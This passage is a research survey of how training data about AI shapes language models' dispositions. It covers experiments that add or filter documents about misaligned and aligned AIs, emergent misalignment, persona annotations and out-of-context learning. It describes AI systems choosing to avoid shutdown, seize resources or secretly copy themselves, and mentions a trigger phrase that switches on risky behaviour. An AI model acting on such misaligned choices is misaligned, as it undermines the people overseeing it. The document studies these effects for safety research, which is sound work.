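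The link with counts can also weaken as a model learns. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transcripts of conversations with young children. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech, so the model had to learn that the "book" a child picks up is the "book" someone mentions. They measured how much the scene token helped the model predict the spoken word, and counted how many 512-token stretches of training text contained both.

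In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the counts explained a rapidly growing share of the differences between words early in training. That share then fell, even as the scene tokens became more helpful. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models began with surface co-occurrence and moved on to richer features. Another possible reason, suggested by the thresholds for facts, is that further appearances stop making a difference once most words have appeared together often enough. In LSTMs, an older design, the fit to the counts kept improving while the scene tokens helped very little, so a close fit can mean that a model has learned little besides co-occurrence.

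This need not contradict the stable correlation for stereotypes. Every spoken "book" has a correct referent that a better model can identify, but next-token prediction does not push a model away from a stereotype that its corpus supports.

### Editing the documents and training again

A correlation doesn't show that the counted documents cause the behaviour. To test for causation, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, went back to early checkpoints of OLMo 2, changed some of the documents that came next, and repeated that stretch of training. They kept the rest of the data the same and in the same order.

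They first chose facts that the model had just learned, such as the capital of France. They then replaced every document in the latest batch that mentioned both the subject and the object, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on those facts fell but remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that baseline only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which made up 17% to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

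The reverse edit also worked in part. Bringing forward documents from the next batch raised accuracy on questions about facts that the model would otherwise have learned later. Accuracy did not reach 100%, although the original model answered all of these questions correctly at the next checkpoint.

So the edit shifted the model's behaviour in the expected direction, but only part of the way. The experiment probably understates the total effect of co-occurrence, because the retraining covered just 150 or 500 steps and the model had already trained on earlier, unedited batches. The model may also have learned facts by combining documents that each mentioned only half of the pair.

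Another experiment tested gender bias, which is closer to a disposition. The task was to identify which person a pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Nadkarni and colleagues measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that went against it. They found professions that the model stereotyped and reversed the stereotypical pronouns in every document in the batch that mentioned those professions. Bias fell in both the 1B and 7B models, for both male- and female-stereotyped professions. They measured this immediately after training on the edited batch, so the result does not show whether the change would last through the rest of pretraining or through post-training.

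For questions with no obvious pair of terms to count, the researchers searched for the 1,000 documents that best matched the keywords of each question and its answer, then replaced them. The 1B model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48% on selected science questions and from 90% to 76% on selected questions from a broad knowledge test. Traits such as deceitfulness also have no fixed pair of terms, so a forecaster may have to search for relevant documents in a similar way.

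### What a count leaves out

These experiments help explain why a count can correlate with behaviour without being its main cause. A corpus in which "lazy" often appears near "Italy" probably also contains jokes and anecdotes that portray Italians as lazy without using either word. The people who write finetuning dialogues may share the prejudice. The count and the behaviour then have a common cause, so removing the counted sentences would change the model less than the correlation suggests.

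Many counts also come from only part of the training text. Yahia and colleagues used a random sample of web text for OLMo 2 and the first 10,000 training steps for Pythia. Partial counts work well for common words but poorly for rare ones, since a pair that appears 50 times in a full corpus would appear, on average, once in a 2% sample. The developers of most leading models don't publish their corpora, so an outsider would have to count in a different corpus and assume that the two are alike.

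Window size matters more for some associations than for others. Merullo and colleagues got almost the same numbers whether they counted facts within whole documents or within the shorter sequences that the model reads, but for verb tenses the two methods differed by three years in the first stage. The problem could be worse for characters, because a novel may introduce a computer in the first chapter and reveal its treachery in the last. A 40-word window would miss that connection, but a window as long as the book would link the computer to every crime in the story.

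Co-occurrence counts don't show who did what, whatever the window size. In the pronoun experiment, a document qualified if it contained the profession and a pronoun, whether or not they referred to the same person. Nadkarni and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge samples of the documents their methods matched to factual questions. Depending on the questions and the method, only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer correctly.

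Even a perfect record of who did what would miss traits that a text only implies. In one experiment from *Story Imprinting*, a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheet tasks. The character gave helpful advice about these tasks and never mentioned disliking them, so a count of characters who complained about spreadsheets would have been zero. After training on such stories, the assistant stated the preference openly when given a choice.

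### Political views and self-description

Most of the outcomes so far are facts, stereotypes or points of grammar. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examines political stance, which is closer to an assistant's dispositions. It compares the stance of training documents on various policies with the stance of models trained on them, and finds an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3 7B, the correlation was 0.91 between the midtraining data and the base model, and 0.96 between the finetuning data and the finetuned model.

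The figures are high but uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.98 for the base model. They also depend on judging the stance of whole documents, which requires much more than counting words. If the pretraining, midtraining and finetuning data all lean the same way on the same policies, each will correlate with the final model, whichever of them is responsible.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) is the nearest work on text about AI specifically. It traces where models' statements about themselves come from by counting self-descriptive phrases in two pretraining corpora and two post-training datasets, then comparing the counts with about 90,000 continuations from Pythia and OLMo 2 models at different stages of training. The stock wording chatbots use to deny being conscious was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of finetuning dialogues.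 Supervised finetuning made the models speak as AIs by default, and preference training then suppressed claims to be conscious.

A forecaster who had counted only the pretraining corpus would therefore have missed the denials. But when Šekrst removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, the finetuned models largely went back to describing themselves as the base models had. Even with the formatting, the finished assistant described a typical human day when asked to write its own diary. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 diaries. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger assistants with more post-training may describe themselves more consistently.

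Self-description is not the same as a wish for power or a readiness to deceive. No published study appears to have counted how often AI characters in a corpus show these traits and correlated the counts directly with an assistant's dispositions. Such a study would need a set of assistants that had the same post-training but were pretrained on corpora that portray AI differently, and developers rarely produce such a set in their ordinary work. Tice and colleagues made a small one by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora that differed in their text about AI.

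## Pretraining models with text about AI removed or added

Tice and colleagues trained four main models, each on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the models the test's format. One model got all this text unchanged, and another got it with most of the text about AI removed. The other two got the full text plus machine-written documents about AIs, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

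The researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", excluded a document on their own. A word like "robot" excluded a document only if the document also contained a word such as "kills", "manipulates" or "dangerous", so part of the filter is a co-occurrence rule that covers the whole document. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace what they removed.

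Language models wrote the added documents based on questions from the test. Claude Opus 4.5 had written 2,671 of the test questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these questions, the language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents are written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and other genres. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them.

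The table gives the share of misaligned choices for each base model, when the prompt said that it was an AI.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the aligned action. Removing text about AI strengthened that preference, and adding text about aligned AIs strengthened it far more, including on questions the added text didn't cover. Adding text about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned actions by six points on the questions it covered and had no effect on the others.

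### Why the good examples had more effect

The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis predicts the direction of these changes but not their very different sizes. Tice and colleagues point out that a model trained without text about AI has seen almost nothing about how an AI acts when the stakes are high. It has seen fewer examples of bad behavior, but nothing has replaced them with examples of good behavior. The aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, sees its appeal and decides against it, so the model learns both what the temptation is and how an AI responds to it.

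The bad examples may also have had a weak effect because ordinary web text already contains many depictions of treacherous machines, so more of them added little new information. Careful accounts of an AI turning down power are rare. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of text had a much larger effect when it came later. In another run, the researchers trained the finished unfiltered model on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about misaligned AIs. The misalignment rate rose to 74% on the matched questions and 68% on the others. That model had seen less than a tenth as much of the added text as the one that scored 51%.

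The six-point rise is therefore not an upper limit on the effect of bad examples. In the run that produced it, the model's misalignment rate unexpectedly fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about misaligned AIs stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup and offer no firm explanation.

A forecast based on token counts would have been inaccurate here. The blocklist flagged about 46.5 billion tokens of pretraining text, and the aligned documents added only 5 billion, yet the misalignment rate fell by four fifths. One reason may be that the flagged text mentions AI mostly in passing, while the added documents are almost entirely about an AI's decision.

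Another experiment by the researchers suggests that what the good AI does in the text matters. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and steadfast AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, an AI companion. These stories totalled 881 million tokens, compared with about 500 million for the decision documents in the comparable run, but they lowered the misalignment rate much less. A second set of stories, about a virtuous character named only by a newly invented token, also did worse than the decision documents. Someone predicting from how often AI appears with goodness might have expected the novels to work better. The researchers suggest that long stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may not generalize from a fictional AI's kindness to honesty about its own successor.

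### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations followed by about 270,000 preference pairs. The next table shows misaligned choices on the matched questions, and includes the runs in which the researchers added documents late. "Midtraining" means they added the documents only in the 50-billion-token midtraining stage, and "end" means they added them in an extra billion tokens after it.

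| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training, "You are an AI assistant" | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Misaligned AIs, end | 74% | 48% | 43% |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
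| Aligned AIs, midtraining | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Aligned AIs, end | 1% | 14% | 9% |

The advantage of the model with text about aligned AIs added throughout pretraining shrank from 36 points to 29 with the plain prompt, and to about 24 when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. It also lasted through another 728 million tokens of finetuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code.

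This does not refute Evan Hubinger's argument that post-training far outweighs the influence of the corpus. The safety examples in this post-training mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test measures deception and power-seeking. An AI that would secretly copy itself to another server might still refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Post-training that targeted the tested behaviour might have closed much more of the gap.

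The aligned documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. The researchers finetuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the rest. For example, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship".

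The Persona Selection Model is consistent with this result. The aligned documents cut the odds of a misaligned choice by a factor of about eight. In the forum example, a single sample of insecure code multiplied the odds that the speaker was malicious by 16. If the real figures are similar, a whole dataset of harmful answers would easily outweigh the effect of the aligned documents. A forecast based on the corpus would then be useful only as long as later training does not affect the trait.

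### When bad text makes a better model

The strangest result in the table is for the model with text about misaligned AIs added throughout pretraining. It was the worst of the four main base models, but after post-training its misalignment rate was well below the unfiltered model's. The same happened on the questions without documents, where the rates with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt were 15% for this model and 31% for the unfiltered one.

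Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They take the idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small, 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, with two runs at each level.

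Their explanation concerns the geometry of a model's internal representations. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. For concept i, with a direction given by the unit vector vᵢ, Li and colleagues define entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. With N concepts in M dimensions, the most entangled concept has a value of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). In the researchers' toy model, 12 concepts share 4 dimensions, so this minimum is about 0.43. The trained toy models had much higher values, around 0.8. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was even higher, but decreased as the researchers added more examples.

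If toxicity is rare in a corpus, the model's direction for it may overlap with its direction for something harmless, such as slang. Suppressing toxicity would then damage the model's use of slang, which would limit how strongly a developer could intervene. With more toxic text in the corpus, the model gives toxicity a more distinct direction, which a developer can suppress with less harm to the model's other abilities.

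In the larger experiment, adding 4chan text made the untreated base models more toxic, as expected, but the treated models behaved differently. The table compares a model trained on clean text with one whose corpus was 10% 4chan. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Clean corpus | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32 | 29 |
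| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39 | 38 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 |

Steering here means shifting the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. Weak steering barely harmed general text prediction in either model, but strong steering harmed it more, especially in the 4chan model. Adding 4chan text beyond 10% made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. Supervised finetuning barely benefited, so the advantage depends on the method a developer uses.

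So a filter that makes a base model less toxic can make the final assistant more toxic. It is less clear whether this explains the reversal in the AI experiment. Adding documents about misaligned AIs late in training did not make post-training more effective than it was for the unfiltered model, since those assistants ended up at 47% and 48%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered one. Perhaps a model has to form a distinct representation early, or half a billion tokens are too few. Part of the drop also came before post-training, in the first steps of midtraining, when no one was trying to suppress anything. Tice and colleagues have released the models, so researchers could test the idea by analyzing the models' representations.

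### What else could explain the results

The results on questions without matching documents show that the models did more than memorise answers. But these questions are a weak test of generalization, because the same language model wrote them and the questions with matching documents, in the same format and on the same subject. In both sets, the misaligned action would help an AI keep its goals, gain resources or avoid shutdown. A model could learn to reject that kind of option without learning to behave well more generally.

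On a separate personality questionnaire, the base model trained on text about aligned AIs scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered model. Broader traits such as agreeableness hardly changed, and post-training removed most of the differences. The model trained without text about AI scored higher than the unfiltered one on these two traits, so the filter looks harmful on this questionnaire although it looks beneficial on the other test. The researchers think this model had learned little about how an AI should answer, so its answers were closer to random.

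Small models often favour whichever of the two options comes first. Every question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. If a model answered a quarter of the questions by position and picked the misaligned action in 31% of the rest, it would score 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 31%, or about 36%. The unfiltered model had the strongest order bias, so part of the gap between it and the filtered model may reflect confusion about the format.

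The correct answers are also obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI, so the questions distinguish the two characters. This result is weak evidence of what a model would do over a long task with real tools, where the misaligned action isn't listed as a multiple-choice option. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests similar interventions on frontier models and in more realistic settings, which the original study did not cover.

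Each kind of model had only one training run, because a run cost about $35,000. The error bars show variation across prompt wordings, not random seeds. Yahia and colleagues found that ten models trained on identical data could differ by 3.9 points in overall stereotype bias. If scores on the misalignment test vary about as much, chance could account for much of the rise from 45% to 51%, but not for the fall from 45% to 9%.

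The filtered run is also hard to interpret because the blocklist removed text about helpful AIs as well as treacherous ones, along with technical writing, company news and ethics debates. One removed document was a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a networking course and the guest imagines war between humans and an equally intelligent species. The fall from 45% to 31% shows that something in this mixture pushed the model towards misaligned choices, but not that depictions of bad AIs did. To test that, a researcher would have to remove only the documents in which an AI behaves badly, and compare the result with removing equally many in which an AI behaves well.

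Finally, ordinary development can produce similar scores without any of these documents. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, two finished assistants from the Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, chose the misaligned action in 8% and 13% of cases. They are about the same size as the models in the experiment but had far more training. The added documents brought a lightly trained model to roughly the same scores, but this doesn't show how much they would improve a well-trained one.

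### A persona from the first token

Minder and colleagues annotated ordinary documents with short comments in the voice of the assistant they wanted, rather than adding descriptions of AIs. A language model wrote the comments according to a constitution, a list of 35 principles on matters such as honesty, harm and autonomy. Each comment responds in the first person to the text before it and cites any relevant principles. A special marker precedes each comment and later introduces the assistant's turn in conversation.

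The comments appear in about 10% of documents but average 53 tokens each, so they make up 0.55% of the training text. Half of the annotated text comes from documents that an automatic classifier rated as harmful, and the rest from a random sample of harmless ones. The model learns to predict both the document and the comments, but the researchers prevented it from using a comment to predict the text that follows.

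They trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Two were trained without comments, and one of these also learned nothing from the documents rated harmful. The other three were trained with comments throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, or in both. They then finetuned all five on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the answers expressed the same persona as the comments.

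The model with comments throughout pretraining scored 67% on a four-choice test of the constitution's principles, compared with 55% for the model with none. Guessing would score 25%. A second test used moral dilemmas written by other researchers. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug. Comments throughout pretraining lowered the rate of risky choices by 18 points. Comments only in midtraining gave no such improvement, and neither did the filter.

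Judging by their choices in the dilemmas, the models' priorities also changed: those that had comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other three favoured learning and creativity. The improvement did not extend to dilemmas about whether an AI should accept correction by humans, where the model with no comments made the fewest risky choices.

The filter may have failed partly because its classifier was inaccurate. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model recheck 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most severe category. The stronger model put only 2.7% of them in that category and rated 61% as benign. Typical misclassified documents included safety data sheets, source code and website registration records. The filter also left harmless text about AI in place, so its failure does not contradict the gains from the AI blocklist.

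The documents about aligned AIs produced a large difference between base models, which post-training then reduced. In this experiment, finetuning widened the gap on the dilemmas between models trained with and without comments, from 3 points to 18. A forecaster who had tested only the base models would have predicted almost no effect. The benefit on the dilemmas did not appear when the researchers finetuned on the same prompts with the original answers. They call the connection between the persona in the corpus and the assistant "persona binding".

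Another experiment shows that some of the content came from pretraining. The researchers removed from the finetuning data every conversation that cited a particular principle. Averaged over five principles, the model with comments throughout still cited the missing principle 21% as often as it did after the full finetuning, while the model with no comments never cited it.

### Early or late

The two studies seem to disagree about when to add text about AI. If adding it late is enough, a developer can adjust an existing base model, which costs less than pretraining a new one. Methods such as model spec midtraining, which uses documents about how the assistant should behave, depend on late additions working.

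Tice and colleagues conclude that adding documents late gives most of the benefit. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs only at the end did as well as the one trained on them throughout, at 9%. Minder and colleagues conclude that values must be present in training from the start. In their study, the advantage of early comments over late ones on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points in the larger model. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, so the best timing depends on the behaviour even within this study.

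The results for documents about AI are less favourable to late additions than the conclusion suggests. The later the aligned documents were added, the lower the base model's misalignment rate, but post-training undid much more of the gain in the two late runs than in the run with documents throughout. With the plain prompt, post-training raised the rate from 9% to 12% for documents throughout, from 6% to 20% for documents added in midtraining, and from 1% to 14% for documents added at the end. The effect of early text may therefore last better, even though late text has a stronger immediate effect. Quantity could also explain this, because the model with documents throughout got about 11 times as many tokens of them. Minder and colleagues avoided that problem by giving the early and late models exactly the same comments.

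Several differences in design could account for the rest of the disagreement.

The most likely explanation is that the documents about AI are closer to the test than the comments are. The documents show an AI facing nearly the same choice as in the question, so a model may need only a little recent training to learn what an AI does in such cases. The comments respond to web pages on any topic, and a model must generalize from them to a dilemma about drug trials, which may take much longer exposure. Consistent with this, the gap between early and late comments grew with scale on the dilemmas and on the harder questions about the constitution, but not on the constitution test as a whole.

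The late stages also differed in more than their timing. The AI documents went into a normal midtraining mix as 1% of the text, or into the extra billion tokens as half of it. The late comments replaced the normal end of pretraining. For about 73,000 steps, instead of the usual 25,000, the model saw annotated documents but learned to predict only the comments in them. In one of the smaller runs, comments appeared from the start, but the model did not learn to predict the harmful documents around them. On the constitution test, it scored close to the model with no comments. So the late comments may have been weak partly because the model did not learn to predict the documents along with them, and not only because they came late.

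The finetuning differed too. Minder and colleagues used data that matched the persona in the comments, which may have favoured the model that had been trained on this persona longest. The other study used a general-purpose mix with no particular connection to the added documents.

The evidence for growth with scale comes from two model sizes, with one run of each kind at each size, and the larger model had both more parameters and more text. If parameters alone were responsible, early text should have had a clear advantage in the models with 6.9 billion parameters, but other design differences weaken that comparison. A better test would swap the materials. One model would get the comments late, mixed in small amounts into normal midtraining. Another would get the AI documents early or late, in equal amounts, and then be tested on dilemmas that weren't used to write those documents.

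A third study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results. It kept the data sources fixed and began measures such as removing and rephrasing harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% to 60% often gave the most robust models, especially after further finetuning on harmless data. Starting at the beginning worked better when the generation method itself steered towards safe output. Earlier starts also made safe and harmful examples easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity. The latest start still left 40% of pretraining to go, so the results don't cover the final tenth, where the other two studies disagree.

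## Learning behaviour from descriptions: out-of-context learning

Tice and colleagues added documents to pretraining that showed an AI facing almost the same choices as in the test. Much of the web's text about AI is less direct. For example, a news report may mention that a company's chatbot flatters its users without quoting any of its replies. For such text to affect behaviour, a model has to turn the description into actions when the description isn't in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, or out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the context window, the text the model is processing.

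### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and gave each a behaviour. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark answers with a country's telephone code. The researchers finetuned the base model GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of Pangolin answering in German. They then prompted the model with Pangolin's name and a question in English, and checked whether it answered in German.

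To succeed, the model must retrieve the description from training when it sees the name in the prompt, then use that description to choose its next words as it writes. Pretraining gives the model practice at this because it rewards predictions that suit the speaker.

Finetuning on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot failed. Average accuracy across the seven habits was at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to scoring noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. A model that mastered one habit and failed at the other six would score 14%, so the result shows that the effect exists but not that it is strong. Larger models did better. Even the smallest learned to recite the descriptions, but they were much worse at acting on them.

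A weak effect can still matter once reinforcement learning begins. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model finetuned without descriptions of Pangolin only made its reviews more positive, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. A model finetuned on the descriptions was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, though the two finetuning sets differed by less than 10%. Afterwards, the second model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named chatbots other than Pangolin.

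A model can also infer a character from its behaviour. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots. They then showed it a conversation in which it had apparently been answering in German, and asked for its name. GPT-4o often answered Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, but it struggled to identify the other two. It was also easier to train, step by step, to prefer words beginning with vowels if it had first been finetuned on descriptions of a chatbot with that habit.

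### When descriptions and examples disagree

An assistant's post-training consists mostly of examples, while its pretraining corpus contains many statements about AI that may contradict them. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) created such a conflict on a small scale. They finetuned a Llama 2 chat model on conversations in which it helped with broken objects but refused all medical questions. The same data included statements that the model should give advice about particular body parts, which never came up in the conversations. These statements raised the log-odds of answering questions about those body parts by 0.58. That would raise a 1% chance of answering to about 1.8%, although the paper gives 3%.

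The second experiment tests whether the model was merely matching words. The models wrote profiles of teachers from various countries. In the examples, 80% of European teachers were men and 80% of African teachers were women, or the reverse. For a few countries, the data contained no examples, only statements that contradicted the pattern for their continent. The table shows how far the statements moved the log-odds of the teacher's gender in the stated direction.

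| Version of the experiment | GPT-3 (175B) | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Statements say "men" and "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Statements name only cities, test names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Statements name the country, test names its capital | 0.31 | 0.35 |

A shift of 0.52 would raise a 20% chance to 30%, and one of 1.46 would raise it to 52%. In the second row, the word the model must produce never appears alongside the country in the statements, yet about two thirds of the effect remains. Counting exact words would therefore miss most of what the model learned. But "women" and "female" are close in meaning, so a looser association between the country and women could still explain the result. The effect grew surprisingly little between the smallest GPT-3 model and the largest.

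A statement's source may affect how much a model learns from it. Berglund and colleagues attributed conflicting descriptions of chatbots to two invented news outlets, and included evidence that one outlet was usually right. When that outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated its version for 92% of new chatbots. When both outlets were right half the time, it did so for 60%. The experiment tested only whether the model repeated a description, not whether it acted on it.

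Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that earlier training can change how a model learns from later text. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, and trained a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" together with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition had one of two random tags, depending on whether it matched the answers. In a second stage, they trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, without any questions. The model then answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the tag previously used for matching definitions than about people whose definitions had the other tag.

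The difference was small, and the model had also learned some of the unreliable definitions, which the researchers think was probably because the two names appeared next to each other. They also tried the plain words "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model learned the "is" statements better when tested on the person's name, but not when tested on facts such as the person's country. It apparently still learned something about xyz and Cleopatra from "xyz is not Cleopatra".

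### Facts that no document contains

A corpus can also imply something that none of its documents states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) finetuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances between real cities and places with names like "City 50337". One was Paris, but the training data gave only its distance and direction from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. After about 5,000 examples per place, the model named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the country and its food, with no written reasoning and none of the distances in the prompt.

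In another task, models were trained on the results of individual coin flips and had to report the coin's bias. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities the models gave were enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. GPT-3.5 did worse on all the tasks when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them.

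Counting words such as "reckless" would miss a preference for risk that appears only in an AI's choices across a thousand documents. However, Treutlein and colleagues found that models were unreliable at inferring complicated patterns. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions, models did better than chance at identifying them but still did poorly. The researchers thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

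### A constant vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked at what changes inside a model when it learns in this way. They used LoRA, a cheap method of finetuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If h is the list of numbers that represents the text at some point inside the model, the add-on changes it to

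h + Δ(h)

In principle, Δ(h) could differ for every input. In one experiment, researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose either the risky or the safe option in varied scenarios, without labelling the options. The model learned to describe itself as risk-seeking or cautious accordingly. With an add-on in a single layer, Δ(h) pointed along almost the same line everywhere, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The add-on was close to a constant vector v, which shifts the model towards a concept whatever the text is about. For the cautious model, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Training a single vector directly, instead of an add-on, worked about as well or better.

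A constant vector applies regardless of context. If training on investment choices adds a vector for risk, the model should also favour risk in medicine and sport, and describe itself as more risk-seeking. How far the trait spreads would depend on what the base model already associates with that direction, which patterns in the pretraining corpus could influence. A narrower rule, such as taking risks only with money, needs an additional mechanism to switch the vector on and off.

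Some of what a model learns, however, applies only in certain contexts. For hidden cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only where the code name appeared, so the knowledge stayed attached to the name. If the fictional chatbots work in the same way, which they did not test, a description of Pangolin would affect Pangolin, while examples of an unnamed assistant's choices would affect the assistant in general. Even a vector added at the same position in every prompt can have a conditional effect. In one case, such a vector produced risky choices only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, apparently because the model's existing attention mechanism had picked up the trigger.

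This account is based on one model and a few tasks. Add-ons in every layer, which are closer to ordinary finetuning, produced almost no generalization on the city and function tasks. Retraining with another random seed gave quite different vectors for the same function, so knowing the concept is not enough to predict which vector a model will learn.

### What a document asserts and what it merely contains

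If learning amounts to strengthening a connection between things, what a document asserts about them may not matter much. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalization or Hallucination?* with invented people. The training data said that some of them lived in Paris and spoke French, but gave only the city for others. Five models inferred the missing language almost perfectly. The researchers then paired facts with no causal link, such as the sport someone plays and the music they like. No document said that the two facts go together, but the pairing was consistent across a fifth of the people.

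The models also extended these accidental pairings to new people, though less well. The researchers ranked ten possible answers from 0 (most likely) to 9 and averaged the rank of the answer that fitted the pairing. A model that had learned only what type of answer to give, such as a kind of music, would average 2. For sport and music, the five models averaged between 0.17 and 1.28. For profession and favourite colour, they averaged between 0.82 and 1.84, so some models had barely learned the pairing.

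Their mathematical explanation uses a one-layer transformer. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends towards solutions in which a certain product of two weight matrices has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which stays small when a few shared directions account for most of the product). Storing a sport and its usual music along one shared direction gives a smaller norm than storing them separately. The model then automatically associates a new player of the sport with that music. Whether this happens depends only on the proportion of people for whom the model sees both facts, regardless of whether one fact causes the other. This helps with forecasting from co-occurrence, at least if the forecaster counts by person. The same process could link insecure code to malice in the forum example.

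In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and colleagues reported that models often learn a claim even from documents that label it false, an effect they named "negation neglect". They made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a textbook on the programming language Python. A language model wrote varied documents that treated each claim as true. The researchers then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was fabricated and that no one should believe it.

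They finetuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on the documents for one claim at a time, and asked 50 questions per claim. The belief rate, the share of answers that treated the claim as true, was 2.5% before training, 92.4% after training on documents without warnings, and 88.6% after training on documents with them. It stayed about as high when a warning came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. With the same documents in the model's prompt instead of its training data, the belief rate was only 15.3%, so the model could understand the warnings.

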